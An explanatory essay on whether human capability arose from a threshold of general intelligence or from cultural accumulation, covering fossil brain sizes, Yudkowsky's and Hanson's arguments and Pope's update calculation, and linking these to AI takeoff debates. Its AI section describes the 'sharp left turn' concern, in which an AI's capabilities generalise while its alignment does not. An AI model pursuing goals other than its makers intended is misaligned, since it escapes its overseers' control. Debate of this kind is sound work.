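# Why humans became so capable: a threshold of general intelligence or the accumulation of culture

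## The rise of human capability and the two explanations for it

The human line separated from that of chimpanzees and bonobos, humans' closest living relatives, some six to seven million years ago. For almost all of the time since, human ancestors lived by gathering and hunting and changed their surroundings little. Humans now farm, and they also write, run factories and do science, which no other species has done. One explanation for this difference is that human brains crossed a threshold of general intelligence. The competing explanation is that humans with fairly ordinary learning ability began to accumulate knowledge across generations through culture.

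### What happened, and when

The dates below are the usual reference points. Specialists still argue over several of them, and over how quickly technology changed in between.

- 5.5 to 6.3 million years ago: the human and chimpanzee lines split, by the estimate of Yoo, Rhie and colleagues (2025), in *Complete sequencing of ape genomes*. The oldest fossil that anthropologists have proposed for the human side, a skull from Chad, is six to seven million years old, so bones and genes do not quite agree.
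- 3.3 million years ago: someone struck the oldest known stone tools, at Lomekwi 3 in Kenya. Key (2026), in *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture*, puts the start of the Oldowan industry (simple sharp flakes knocked off a stone core) at about 2.9 million years ago and that of the Acheulean, with its shaped hand-axes, at about 1.75 million. Fire use is possible from 1.5 million years ago and certain by 780,000.
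- From about 2 million years ago: brains in the genus *Homo* grow well beyond ape size.
- About 300,000 years ago: *Homo sapiens* appears. According to *Pan-African model explains Homo sapiens genetic and morphological evolution* (2026), the earliest fossils that resemble living people come from places as far apart as Morocco, Ethiopia and South Africa.
- About 50,000 years ago: a small population leaves Africa and becomes the source of most Eurasian ancestry, as Hallett, Leonardi and colleagues (2025), in *Major expansion in the human niche preceded out of Africa dispersal*, describe. Earlier groups had also left, but contributed little or nothing to the genes of people alive today.
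- 12,000 to 10,000 years ago: farming begins. Longman and Shaw (2025), in *Homo sapiens, industrialisation and the environmental mismatch hypothesis*, count about a dozen independent centres.
- A little over 5,000 years ago: scribes at Uruk, in southern Iraq, use proto-cuneiform, one of the first writing systems. Antiquity's *Rolling back the origins of writing* (2024) gives 3350 to 3000 BC for the first examples.
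- Late 1700s: the Industrial Revolution starts in Britain.

Farming therefore occupies roughly the last 0.2 per cent of the time since the split, and industry about 0.004 per cent. Some 96 per cent of the history of *Homo sapiens* had passed before anyone farmed.

The brain is the obvious place to look for a cause. Tattersall, Raia and Grimaud-Herve (2023), in *Endocranial volumes and human evolution*, compiled measurements of the space inside fossil skulls, which is a close proxy for brain volume. They give 405 ml for the average chimpanzee and 1,330 ml for living humans, about 3.3 times as much. A selection of their averages shows the path between:

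| Species | Mean volume (ml) | Skulls measured |
|---|---|---|
| *Sahelanthropus tchadensis* (the skull from Chad) | 360–370 | 1 |
| *Australopithecus afarensis* | 446 | 4 |
| *Homo habilis* | 609 | 6 |
| *Homo erectus* (Java and China) | 959 | 15 |
| *Homo neanderthalensis* | 1,415 | 25 |
| *Homo sapiens*, Ice Age | 1,499 | 29 |
| *Homo sapiens*, living | 1,330 | over 500 |

The early brain-size figures rest on a handful of skulls, but the order of events is fairly secure, and it does not fit a simple account in which bigger brains produced better technology step by step. Creatures with brains only slightly larger than a chimpanzee's made the first stone tools, and Tattersall and colleagues find no accompanying growth in brain size. Brains have shrunk by about 11 per cent since the Ice Age, while people took up farming, writing and industry. Neanderthals had larger brains than living humans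 and never farmed, but this is weaker evidence because they died out around 40,000 years ago, when *Homo sapiens* did not farm either.

Researchers disagree about how hominin brain size increased. Tattersall and colleagues see an irregular, episodic record in which at least three lineages evolved larger brains separately. Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024), in *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, analysed 285 skulls and repeated the analysis on 1,000 versions of the data to account for uncertainty in dates, body weights and family trees. They found that brain size increased gradually within species, and faster in later species. Neither account includes a jump in brain size just before farming began.

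The origins of farming also limit the possible explanations. People took up farming independently in settings that ranged from tropical forests to deserts and high mountains, according to *Unravelling domestication* (2025). The mental capacity for it was probably already old and widespread, and something else was missing, since a dozen scattered populations are unlikely to have each acquired a new gene for cleverness within a few thousand years of one another. Hallett and colleagues similarly argue that people's later success outside Africa did not depend on one widespread invention or a sudden gain in cognitive capacity. Their model of 479 dated layers from African sites shows that people began moving into a wider range of habitats, from rainforest to desert, about 70,000 years ago. The model measures where people lived, not how they thought, so the claim about cognition is an inference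 from the archaeological record, which would not reveal a change in the brain that left no early trace in stone.

### Inventing, learning and the abilities of a population

"Humans are more capable than chimpanzees" can mean at least three things, and much of the argument comes from sliding between them.

Individual invention, social learning and collective capability are distinct, as the mobile phone shows. Individual invention is what a person can work out unaided, and one person alone with the raw ores could not make a phone in a lifetime. Social learning lets people do far more than they could invent. The same person can learn to use a phone in an afternoon by watching a friend, and with some years of teaching could learn to design its antenna or write its software. Collective capability is what a population can do. Miners, chemists, engineers and programmers together make phones by the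 million, although none of them knows every step from the ore to the finished device.

A contributor to the forum discussion *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* makes the same point about arithmetic, arguing that most people can learn mathematics but few would have invented Arabic numerals. Another complains that debates about "human-level" intelligence mix up a modern educated person, humanity as a whole, and a random *Homo sapiens* from history. These are very different standards. A hunter of 40,000 years ago may have had much the same brain as a modern engineer but belonged to a population that could not smelt copper.

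Farming, science and industry are collective achievements, so by themselves they are little evidence of how far a single human, without teachers or books, would outperform a single chimpanzee. The gap between individuals might be enormous and produce the gap between groups, or it might be modest and grow large only when many people learn from one another for a long time.

Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than leopards, yet they do not dominate leopards, and leopards sometimes kill them. Among nonhuman animals, greater intelligence does not seem to bring control over rivals or surroundings. Humans look like an exception, which suggests a difference in kind. This argument is offered as an amateur's musing, and it leaves open whether the difference lies in the individual or in the group.

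### Three speeds of gaining information

Genetic evolution is the slowest way for a lineage to acquire useful information. Individuals differ in their genes, some leave more offspring than others, and the mix of genes in the population shifts a little. In humans, each step takes 20 years or more.

Within-lifetime learning is the learning a brain does between birth and death. It is continuous and far faster than evolution. By one rough estimate, a human brain makes over a billion small adjustments in one generation. The drawback is that whatever a person learns but does not pass on is lost when they die.

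Culture consists of knowledge, skills and practices that individuals acquire from one another and not through genes. It lets children start from part of what the previous generation learned. Key notes that chimpanzee populations also differ in foraging habits that their members learn from each other. Humans differ from other animals, at least in degree, in having cumulative culture, in which later generations improve on what they inherit until the result exceeds anything one individual could invent alone. In school mathematics, for example, teenagers learn in a few years methods that took many people many centuries to work out, and a few of those teenagers will go on to add to them.

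The three processes also affect one another. Where people kept herds, for instance, natural selection favoured those who could digest milk as adults, so a cultural practice changed human genes. Biologists call this gene-culture coevolution, and Key argues that it began well over two million years ago. In this account, stone tools cut and softened food, which allowed teeth and jaws to shrink. A richer diet could feed a larger brain, and a larger brain could manage more complex foraging. Key concedes that several of the proposed feedback loops still rest on logical conjecture. If the one for the brain is right, though, brain size was partly a product of culture, so it isn't a wholly separate cause. Püschel and colleagues note that the accelerating growth they report would fit such a feedback. However, sociality or language could also have driven that growth.

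### The threshold view and the accumulation view

The threshold view holds that the decisive change happened inside the individual brain. General intelligence here means the ability to solve new problems across many domains, including ones evolution never selected for, such as orbital mechanics. A threshold is a point at which a small change in some underlying quantity produces a large change in what a species can do. On this view, ancestral brains grew or reorganised until a modest further step made our ancestors general reasoners, able to work out tools, farming and science.

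On the accumulation view, humans became so capable because they began passing more of their knowledge from one generation to the next. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that individual brains improved smoothly, but that for a long time this made little difference because most of what each generation learned was lost at death. Once culture carried some of it forward, knowledge accumulated far faster than it had through genetic evolution. Pope attributes human versatility to a widening range of things to learn, not to a small change in the brain's architecture.

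Pope's explanation depends on an overhang, which is an unused resource that produces a large and sudden gain once one obstacle is removed. Here the resource was the learning that brains had been doing all along, and the obstacle was the lack of a way to preserve it.

Both accounts allow for a fairly sudden change, so evidence of suddenness alone cannot decide between them. They differ over whether the change took place in the brain or in culture. If general reasoning arrived with *Homo sapiens*, the threshold account doesn't easily explain why people took nearly 300,000 years to start farming. A defender can reply that knowledge needs time to build up, but then accumulation explains much of the rise in capability. The accumulation account has trouble with the other apes, which also learn during their lives and have some culture. Its defenders must say what humans had that let culture build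 on itself, and the answer may turn out to be a change in the brain.

Mixed positions are also possible. Tattersall and colleagues think that modern human thought began when people invented language, using brains that had already evolved the capacity for it in another way. That would be an abrupt change in how individuals think, as the threshold view requires, but it would come from people starting to use an ability they already had, without any new growth of the brain.

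### Why AI researchers took up the question

Developers improve AI systems partly by making them larger and partly by adjusting their design and training. If a modest change in the size or structure of an ape's brain was enough to lead from stone tools to spacecraft, a modest change in an AI system might bring a comparable jump in capability, with little warning and little time to check the result. If the human jump came from culture instead, a somewhat larger or better network would not necessarily bring such a jump, and human history would be a poor guide to what happens when engineers build one.

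Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and people disagree about how fast and how smooth it will be. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration spread over many. He thought the gradual course more likely, because somebody will usually build a slightly worse version of something before anybody builds the full version. *My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* describes the rise of humans from ape-like ancestors as the usual evidence for a sudden takeoff. Christiano was not persuaded by it, partly because evolution selects for survival and reproduction, not for intelligence itself.

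The term "sharp left turn" comes from Nate Soares, who predicted in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) that AI systems will at some point begin to work very well in domains far from their training, and so become able to reshape the world "in the way that humans reshape the world and chimps don't". He expects that their alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its makers intended, will not carry over. Pope, replying to arguments of this kind, grants that humans went through a sharp left turn but denies that AI training has a comparable store of wasted learning that could later be put to use.

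Some writers use "culture overhang" differently, to mean the stock of human writing that an AI can absorb. In the *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* discussion, one participant imagines somebody in 1950 who has the code and computing power to train a modern language model. The participant doubts that the model could have done very much without the internet to train on.

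## The case for a single threshold of general intelligence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the threshold view. He argued for it in 2008, in a written debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how quickly AI might outgrow its makers, and again in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He returned to it with Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book whose first chapter bears the title "Humanity's Special Power". In outline, the argument runs:

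1. Human brains differ only modestly from those of other apes.
2. Humans have nevertheless mastered many fields for which evolution never selected their ancestors.
3. So some general problem-solving ability must have appeared in the human line, and a fairly small change in the brain was enough to produce it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expand on this in *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, part of the book's online supplement. They note that a peregrine falcon dives at 240 miles an hour and a sperm whale swims miles below the surface, but people have gone faster and deeper in vehicles they designed. No distant human ancestor faced an engineering problem much harder than making a spear, so human genes cannot have evolved to contain the plans for a submarine. People have to learn such things, so Yudkowsky and Soares judge generality by how much a mind can learn, not how much it already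 knows. They compare two newcomers to a town. One memorises a separate route to each shop, and the other studies a map and can then drive anywhere, avoid the traffic or even lay out streets for another town. They suspect human learning is more often like studying the map, but concede that nobody has a formal theory of generality.

Yudkowsky treats generality as a matter of degree. He usually says that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees, and he doubts that such a young species has moved far past whatever thresholds it crossed.

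### How much the brain changed

Yudkowsky says the human brain is about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, though the ratio from skull measurements is 3.3. He does not think size explains much. Natural selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to make a human, the process would probably have taken far less time. He infers that most of the difference lies in what he calls algorithms, or how the brain processes information.

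He then argues that better algorithms made larger brains worth having. The brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. Over time, natural selection should divide energy among the organs so that an extra unit adds equally to reproduction in any of them. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent, and additional thinking had little value, the brain would shrink and the body would use the saved energy elsewhere. Hominin brains grew instead, so additional thinking must have been valuable. Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox. When lighting becomes more efficient, for example, people may spend more on it in total. The reasoning is good evidence that intelligence remained beneficial as it increased, but a steady benefit would have had the same effect on brain size as a sudden one. Human brains have shrunk since the Ice Age, which may mean that the benefit has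 since levelled off, and Yudkowsky allows for this possibility in recent evolution.

The brain's anatomy also changed little. Human brains look like enlarged chimpanzee brains with a bigger prefrontal cortex, and Yudkowsky explains this by the slowness of evolution. A mutation that raises its bearer's reproduction by a fraction *s* has only about a 2*s* chance of spreading through the population, and doing so takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. With an advantage of 3 per cent in a population of 500,000, the mutation has a 94 per cent chance of dying out and otherwise takes 875 generations, or at least 17,500 years, to spread. A second mutation that helps only in combination with the first cannot spread until the first is common. Complex new organs need long chains of such mutations, and a few hundred thousand generations left little time for them.

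However, brains that look much the same from outside can work very differently. Selection on the brain probably intensified once hominins competed mainly by thinking, and Yudkowsky admits that it may have intensified a great deal. If it did, a large gap in ability could have come from a large amount of selection with ordinary returns, and a small change in anatomy or a short stretch of time would not imply a small change in the mind. The first step of the argument is therefore sound for size and gross anatomy but uncertain for the brain's processing, where the threshold is supposed to lie.

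### Dividing the credit

The achievements in the second step are real, but they are the work of whole populations. Yudkowsky himself notes that humans are far more numerous than chimpanzees and communicate far better, and that any share of the Moon landing credited to population size or writing cannot also be credited to better brains. He answers that these causes depend on one another. Even if somebody used brain-computer interfaces to copy skills directly from one chimpanzee to another, he expects that chimpanzees would not understand linear algebra in a million years. Nobody can run that experiment, and a commenter on *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky Jun 2011* questioned the intuition, asking whether 2,500 years of chimpanzee thinking, with insights passed on between generations, would produce nothing interesting. Even if Yudkowsky is right, his example shows only that some difference between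 individual humans and chimpanzees was necessary. That difference could be large or small, and it could have arisen gradually.

The 2008 debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky has more on how a small difference might have grown. Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue set before human history, in which a sceptic points out that chimpanzees share 95 per cent of their genome with hominins and asks why they should not be 95 per cent as good at exchanging ideas. The other speaker has several suggestions:

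- Learning during childhood might build on itself, like compound interest.
- Slightly better machinery for abstraction might make the search for solutions much faster.
- A brain powerful enough to control itself might enter a feedback loop.
- Thinking might have a critical threshold, so that "a single missing gear" separates walking from flying.
- Hominins might have started down a slope on which many genetic changes followed in sequence, while chimpanzees had not yet started.

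He adds that all of these may be true and may multiply one another's effects. Only the missing gear is strictly a single threshold. The rest are ways for an initial advantage to grow, and at least two of them would take many generations.

Hanson accepted that early humans had "stumbled on key brain innovations", but he thought that the vast lead of humans over other animals was due mainly to a barrier between species. Chimpanzees could not acquire these innovations because useful genes hardly ever cross from one species to another. But new ideas spread among humans by imitation and communication, so whoever has one first keeps only a limited lead.

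His fuller account, *General Evolvable Brains*, suggests that the brain is flexible because it contains a very large set of specialised modules that it can connect in many ways, much as a bacterium can live in many environments because it makes more enzymes than it needs at any one time. On this view, human ancestors at some point had enough of these modules, or good enough ones, to copy one another's behaviour reliably. Their abilities barely changed at that moment but began to grow far more quickly, because groups could now search for better practices much faster than genetic evolution could.

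Hanson's account therefore also includes a threshold, in the ability to copy others. Crossing it requires a change in the brain, but the change could be small and would not by itself make anyone a better reasoner. Yudkowsky takes this possibility seriously. He imagines a hundred million people who pass on none of their thinking, and observes that starting to pass on 1 per cent of it might multiply their achievements more than going from 1 to 99 per cent. He finds such a one-time gain more plausible for communication than for generality. But he also raises an objection, asking why, if the great gain came with speech, the printing press seems to have brought much greater returns than speech or writing.

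The third step of the argument goes further than the evidence for the first two. *General intelligence*, an article on the forum LessWrong, proposes only for the sake of argument that some set of factors found in human brains but not chimpanzee brains seems to add up to one central ability. People plainly can learn across many fields, but that doesn't show that a single faculty lets them do so, or that their ancestors lacked it until some particular date. Defenders of a threshold have three different ideas of what the faculty might be.

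### A yes-or-no property

Some proponents of the threshold view compare general intelligence to Turing-completeness, a property of some computing systems. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described a simple machine that can carry out any computation, given the right program and enough time and memory. Computer scientists call a system Turing-complete if it can do the same. A basic pocket calculator is not Turing-complete, and the property does not come in degrees.

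On this view, a general mind must be able to build a mental model of any situation, including an abstract one, which requires something like Turing-completeness. It must also have a planning procedure that can use every model it builds. An animal that tastes a new fruit learns what it is and whether to eat it at the same time. A person who has forgotten noughts and crosses can hear the rules, think for an hour and realise before playing a single game that the centre square is a good move. Defenders of the comparison say that an animal would gain nothing from a concept formed in this way, because its planning could not use it.

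Critics reply that Turing-completeness requires only a little memory and a simple control mechanism, so many animals may already have it, and engineers built it into computers generations ago. Defenders agree, but say that the planning procedure is what matters. Yet programmers have combined planning procedures with universal computers in many ways. One mathematical ideal, AIXI, is an agent that considers every computable model of its surroundings. Practical approximations of it have not outperformed more specialised methods by anything close to the margin we would expect from a decisive threshold. Critics also doubt that animals are as limited as the fruit example implies, since an animal without language can't be told the rules of a game, however well it plans.

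Yudkowsky also rejects the comparison. He thinks some people will never understand linear algebra. If such a person were immortal and never bored, they could use an endless paper tape to simulate the mathematician John von Neumann by hand, and still not understand linear algebra afterward. An immortal mouse would also be over this threshold.

The physicist David Deutsch reaches a related view from the philosophy of science. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he describes people as universal explainers, who can in principle understand anything that anyone can explain. He compares this with other jumps to universality, such as the small change in rules that lets a limited system of numerals express every number. Vinding (2020) argues similarly in *Chimps, Humans, and AI* that goldfish fail to understand people mainly because they seem incapable of any abstract thought, whereas humans can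 think abstractly and so could understand much about minds more capable than their own. Yudkowsky and Soares dispute the claim of universality, pointing out that no human can learn to play chess as well as the best programs, at least within the time limits of the game. That example does not refute Deutsch's claim, which concerns what people could understand in principle. For the same reason, the claim explains little about history, where the question is why people took as long as they did.

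A further objection applies to every version in which generality arrives early and easily. A universal computer still needs programs, and universality guarantees that a suitable program exists if the problem is solvable but doesn't help to find it. There are about 10^30 different strings of 100 binary digits, and most useful programs are far longer than that. Similarly, a mind that could in principle understand metallurgy still has to discover which rocks to heat, and how hot. Defenders answer that general intelligence is what makes such discoveries easier. In Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue, the key is abstraction, which lets a mind infer something about possibilities it has not yet tried. This answer is reasonable, but it gives up the claim that generality is a yes-or-no property, because a mind can be somewhat better or much better at finding useful knowledge. A species that was only just good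 enough would find it slowly.

### A steep stretch on a continuous scale

The psychologists Jessica Cantlon and Steven Piantadosi propose that human intelligence arose from a general increase in the brain's capacity for information, without any new faculty. Their 2024 paper, *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, reviews earlier work on animals and children along with findings from neuroscience and machine learning. According to Carnegie Mellon University's summary, *Rethinking What Makes Human Intelligence Unique*, people did better than other animals on virtually all of the simple tasks, from recognising images and solving analogies to keeping track of social relationships. Cantlon and Piantadosi also support their proposal with mathematical results in which small differences in memory produce large differences in ability.

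A simple count, separate from their own mathematics, shows how this could happen. Someone who can hold four items in mind has 6 pairs to compare and 16 possible subsets to consider. With eight items, there are 28 pairs and 256 subsets. Doubling memory multiplies the number of subsets by sixteen, so a task that depends on combinations may become manageable even though memory itself has grown smoothly. Cantlon summarizes this by saying that differences in degree between humans and other primates lead to differences in kind.

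This version of the threshold view fits the fossils most easily, since brain size rose gradually and the proposal needs no sudden genetic event. But it also makes the change much less sudden, because if capacity rose over two million years, even a steep response to it would probably have taken many thousands of generations. The breadth of the human advantage is good evidence against a narrow difference, but it does not show that capacity is the cause. Human participants in experiments usually already have language and years of instruction, which could also raise performance on nearly everything. Greater capacity would also help people learn from each other as well as reason alone, so a supporter of the accumulation view could accept the proposal almost unchanged.

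In *Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?*, Yudkowsky and Soares write of a "spark of generality" that separates humans from chimpanzees. They leave open whether AI might still need a little more scale, much as human brains are three to four times larger than those of chimpanzees, or some important missing component.

### A missing component

Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky think the component was grammatical. In *Why Only Us* (2016), they trace human language to a single operation, Merge, which joins two elements into a unit that can itself be merged again. "The" and "dog" form a phrase, the phrase joins a verb, and the result can become part of a longer sentence, without limit. They suggest that a small change in the brain made Merge possible sometime between the appearance of *Homo sapiens* and the departure from Africa, and that people used it to think before they used it to communicate.

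Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli argue in *Darwin's mistake* (2008) that other animals lack a kind of relational reasoning. Many animals can notice that two things look alike, but they think only humans reason about the roles that things play in a structure. This lets humans see that a king's relation to a country is roughly like a captain's relation to a ship, although the two pairs look nothing alike. Penn and his colleagues trace the differences between humans and other animals in language, tool use and the understanding of other minds to this one ability.

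Theories that other animals lack one component of human intelligence, which Cantlon and Piantadosi call "silver bullet" theories, make more specific predictions than theories of a general increase in capacity. If they are right, other animals should do badly on tasks that need the missing component, and may do as well as people on other tasks. The finding that people do better on almost every simple task counts against them, but it is not decisive, because relational reasoning, one proposed component, may help with tasks that do not appear to need it.

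Language may also be weaker evidence for a leap in the brain than it seems. Drawing on his book *Harnessed*, the neurobiologist Mark Changizi suggests that culture shaped speech to suit brains that already existed. If so, the mental abilities that language relies on were present before anyone spoke, and culture added speech.

There is a statistical argument against the idea that human intelligence required a component that evolved only by extraordinary luck. Planets where intelligence never evolves have no one to observe them, so its evolution on Earth does not show that it was likely. Yudkowsky, following Hanson, imagines many people who each have five hours to pick five locks, each of which takes at least ten hours on average. The lucky few who open all five do so at roughly even intervals, even if one lock is ten times harder than another. Extremely improbable steps in evolution should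 likewise be far apart in the history of life. The few million years between *Australopithecus* and *Homo sapiens* are too short to be a plausible gap between such steps, so natural selection probably made whatever change was needed without great difficulty.

In *The cognitive niche* (2010), Steven Pinker explains human versatility through abilities that evolved together, without adding a single new component. Plants and animals evolve defences against being eaten, and evolution takes many generations to overcome them. Pinker argues that humans overcome them within a lifetime by working out causes and effects and then making traps, poisons and cooked food. Know-how is more useful to those who can share it, and language makes sharing easy, so intelligence, cooperation and language evolved together, each making the others more useful. People later applied the same abilities to mathematics and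 science by extending concepts of space and force to abstract subjects and combining them. His evidence for this includes everyday speech, in which people describe time and ownership with words for movement. On this account, the ability to master new fields such as physics is a by-product of abilities that were useful to hunters and gatherers, and evolution never had to select for it.

Yudkowsky also writes of a cognitive niche, and thinks it significant that one species dominates it. If each improvement in intelligence were harder to evolve than the last, he argues, other species should have had time to catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none has taken over by being far more poisonous than the rest. But at least three hominin lineages evolved larger brains separately, so humans did have competitors for a long time. That only one survives may be the result of competition between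 similar species, and not evidence of how easily evolution could improve a brain.

### Whether humans are near the minimum

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom describes humans as "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", which filled the niche because it got there first. The argument is that intelligence evolves slowly and civilisation develops quickly, so a lineage that was gradually becoming cleverer would start a civilisation soon after it became clever enough, before evolution could make it much cleverer. The speed of natural selection supports part of this argument. A single gene with a 3 per cent advantage in a population of half a million needs at least 17,500 years to spread, which is longer than humans have farmed.

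That calculation shows only that people have probably not become much more intelligent by nature since farming began. The claim that they were near the minimum intelligence needed when they started also assumes that a lack of intelligence had held them back. *How minimal is our intelligence?* examines this assumption by considering how far the intelligence of the species, and how far other factors, determined when civilisation began.

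The usual alternative explanation for the start of farming is climate. At the end of the last Ice Age, the weather became steadier and growing seasons more reliable, which gave people who had long been able to farm a good reason to do so. Farming began independently in several places, which suggests that the mental capacity for it was old. Rising seas covered the land bridge between Asia and the Americas about 13,000 years ago, before farming began on either side, so the ancestors of the first American farmers must have brought the necessary abilities with them.

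A defender of Bostrom's argument can accept this and say that humans may be somewhat further above the minimum intelligence needed. Ice ages come and go over roughly 100,000 years, which is a short time for brain evolution. *Homo sapiens* already existed during the previous warm period, about 125,000 years ago, but nobody is known to have farmed then. Perhaps people were not yet able to. If so, the ability arrived between that warm period and the current one, and humans are still close to the minimum on an evolutionary scale.

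The reply works only if people 125,000 years ago had everything else that farming requires. They may have been too few, or too thinly spread, to need farming or to keep new techniques alive. They also knew less about plants, tools and storage. Either limitation could have delayed farming by a whole glacial cycle without any difference in the brain. Even if civilisation requires a minimum intelligence, there need not be a threshold in individual minds. If a population begins to accumulate knowledge once its members learn and remember slightly more than each generation loses, civilisation will have a minimum intelligence, but individuals just above it will be hardly any cleverer than those just below.

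## Pope's argument that culture released learning ability already present

Whether knowledge builds up in a population depends partly on how much of it each generation loses. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, published on 11 April 2023, Pope argues that the loss was nearly total before culture, and that preventing even a small part of it was enough to transform human history. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, gave the essay a first prize in its AI Worldviews Contest. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, Mowshowitz (2023) disputes Pope's conclusions about AI, but Pope's account of human history could be right even if those conclusions are wrong.

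### What each generation loses

Pope starts with an ordinary animal species, in which whatever a generation learns is lost when it dies. The next generation starts again with almost the same genes as its parents.

Before they die, humans pass on part of what they have learned. Suppose a woman spends 30 years learning which plants near her camp are poisonous. If nobody learns from her, her granddaughter must find out in the same dangerous way. If she points the plants out, her granddaughter may know them all by the age of ten and can spend the next 30 years working out how to soak the poison from the roots. Pope compares this with knowledge distillation, in which engineers train a new neural network on the outputs of an older one. The granddaughter still has to do the learning herself, rather than receiving a copy of her grandmother's brain, but she has much better material to learn from.

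Pope had been working towards this argument since at least 2022. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022), a series of essays about how people form their values, includes one by Pope on why evolution is a bad analogy for AI. In March 2023 Pope wrote a long reply to a podcast interview with Yudkowsky, and soon added a passage that separates three levels of human learning. The genome sets up the learning process, the connections between neurons store what a person has learned, and moment-to-moment neural activity applies it. Evolution acts on the genome and has very little direct effect on the stored connections, so children must relearn their parents' skills from their surroundings, which may include demonstrations and instruction.

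Pope first used this distinction to explain tastes and values. People today like ice cream, which did not exist when their ancestors evolved, and Yudkowsky treats this as a case of a mind behaving unexpectedly in a new environment. Pope answers that people today learned their tastes in the modern world, not in the Stone Age. They grew up with ice cream, found it rewarding and came to want more. In the April essay, Pope applies the same idea to knowledge, arguing that a person's abilities depend heavily on what there was to learn while they were growing up.

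In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2023), Pope said that genes lay out the regions of the brain and specify a few behaviours, such as keeping the heart beating and probably pulling a hand away from something painful, but contain no understanding of language. Genes can also steer learning in subtle ways. In one experiment, rats learned to avoid a device that sprayed very salty water into their mouths, but went straight to it when researchers injected them with a compound that imitated severe salt deprivation. Pope suggests that their genes had linked a bodily need to something the rats had learned about the world. He also expects genes to account for roughly half of the variation in most human behavioural traits. His argument therefore allows for a strong genetic influence on behaviour, and requires only that genes cannot carry detailed lessons, such as which local roots are poisonous,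 from one lifetime to the next.

### The update calculation

Pope calls evolution the outer optimiser, because it slowly shapes the learner, and the brain's own learning the inner optimiser. To compare their speeds, he assumes that a brain makes two updates a second, which he considers conservative, and that a generation lasts 20 years. An update is one small adjustment to what the brain has stored. The total for one person is:

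2 updates per second × 31.6 million seconds per year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

Evolution takes one step in that time. Pope then supposes that only 1 in 10,000 of the things people learn enters the lasting stock of culture:

1.26 billion ÷ 10,000 ≈ 126,000 lasting updates per generation

He rounds this down and concludes that culture advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution. None of the inputs is a measurement, so the table below shows how much the answer depends on them. The last column is also the number of times faster that culture moves, since evolution takes one step per generation.

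| Assumptions | Updates per generation | Lasting updates |
|---|---|---|
| Pope's figures | 1.26 billion | 126,000 |
| Learning for only 16 hours a day | 842 million | 84,000 |
| Generations of 30 years | 1.89 billion | 189,000 |
| One update every ten seconds | 63 million | 6,300 |
| 1 in a million persists | 1.26 billion | 1,260 |
| One update every ten seconds, and 1 in a million persists | 63 million | 63 |

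Culture is faster in every row. With Pope's other figures unchanged, the two processes would be equally fast only if a single update survived from each lifetime.

All of this assumes that one brain update is worth as much as one evolutionary step. Pope thinks the assumption favours evolution, because the brain probably has a better method of improvement. Mutations are random and most do nothing useful, whereas a brain adjusts itself in response to its errors and rewards. He later clarified that he meant this basic process, not conscious reasoning. Someone who invents a new kind of trap, for example, is using abilities that billions of earlier updates have built.

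The assumption may also favour culture, because a generation of natural selection draws on the births and deaths of a whole population and can act on many genes at once, while Pope's figure for learning comes from one brain. Many of that brain's updates are repetitive or useless to anyone else. A man who walks the same path every day keeps adjusting his brain but soon learns little that is new, and his neighbours are learning the same path. The allowance of 1 in 10,000 is meant to cover such waste, but nobody knows whether it is large enough. On Pope's figures, culture and evolution would be equally fast if one evolutionary step were worth 126,000 lasting updates.

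The historical record suggests that the calculation overstates the speed of early culture. If the human and chimpanzee lines split six million years ago, about 300,000 generations of 20 years have passed. At 126,000 lasting updates per generation, culture would match the evolutionary steps of all those generations in less than 50 years. But *Homo sapiens* lived for more than 14,000 generations before anyone farmed. For most of that time, either far less than 1 in 10,000 of what people learned survived, or a typical update was worth far less than an evolutionary step. The calculation is better evidence that much learning was wasted than of how fast people could put it to use.

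### Why Pope calls the gain one-time

Pope's essay calls culture a "kludgy workaround" for the fact that every learner dies. Culture did not make individual brains learn much faster, in this account, but it let knowledge grow at a pace set by brains instead of genes. Pope argues that this switch could happen only once, because afterwards no other source of fast learning was going entirely to waste.

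Pope's own figures leave room for later gains, though. If only 1 in 10,000 of the things people learn persists, perfect retention would make culture accumulate another 10,000 times faster. Much of the lost learning is surely not worth keeping, such as where someone left an axe. But if better teaching, writing and printing raised the share to 1 in 100, that alone would make culture accumulate a hundred times faster. This may partly answer Yudkowsky's question about why printing seems to have brought greater returns than speech. It also means "one-time" describes the start of accumulation better than it describes what followed.

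Pope has given more than one figure for the size of the gain. Replying to Mowshowitz, he wrote that culture suddenly released about nine orders of magnitude (roughly a billion times) more "effectively leveraged optimization power", a factor close to the number of updates in a lifetime. The 100,000-fold figure includes only the part of that learning that lasts. The larger figure is defensible if it means that everything a person learns now builds on an inherited stock of knowledge, but it isn't an estimate of how much faster that stock grew.

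### Whether brains improved smoothly

Pope thinks that individual brains improved smoothly and that capability rose steeply only once learning could accumulate. This fits the gradual growth in brain size that Püschel and colleagues found. Pope has no direct evidence about the abilities themselves, and nobody can test an extinct hominin. He relies mainly on the view that powerful thinking comes from simple learning processes applied to rich data. In his March 2023 reply to Yudkowsky, he suggested that the main structural difference between human brains and those of other primates is probably scale rather than the relative size of their regions. He pointed out that when people lose a sense, the brain reuses the regions that served it. In the AXRP interview, he added that people who have had only one hemisphere since shortly after birth behave much like everyone else.

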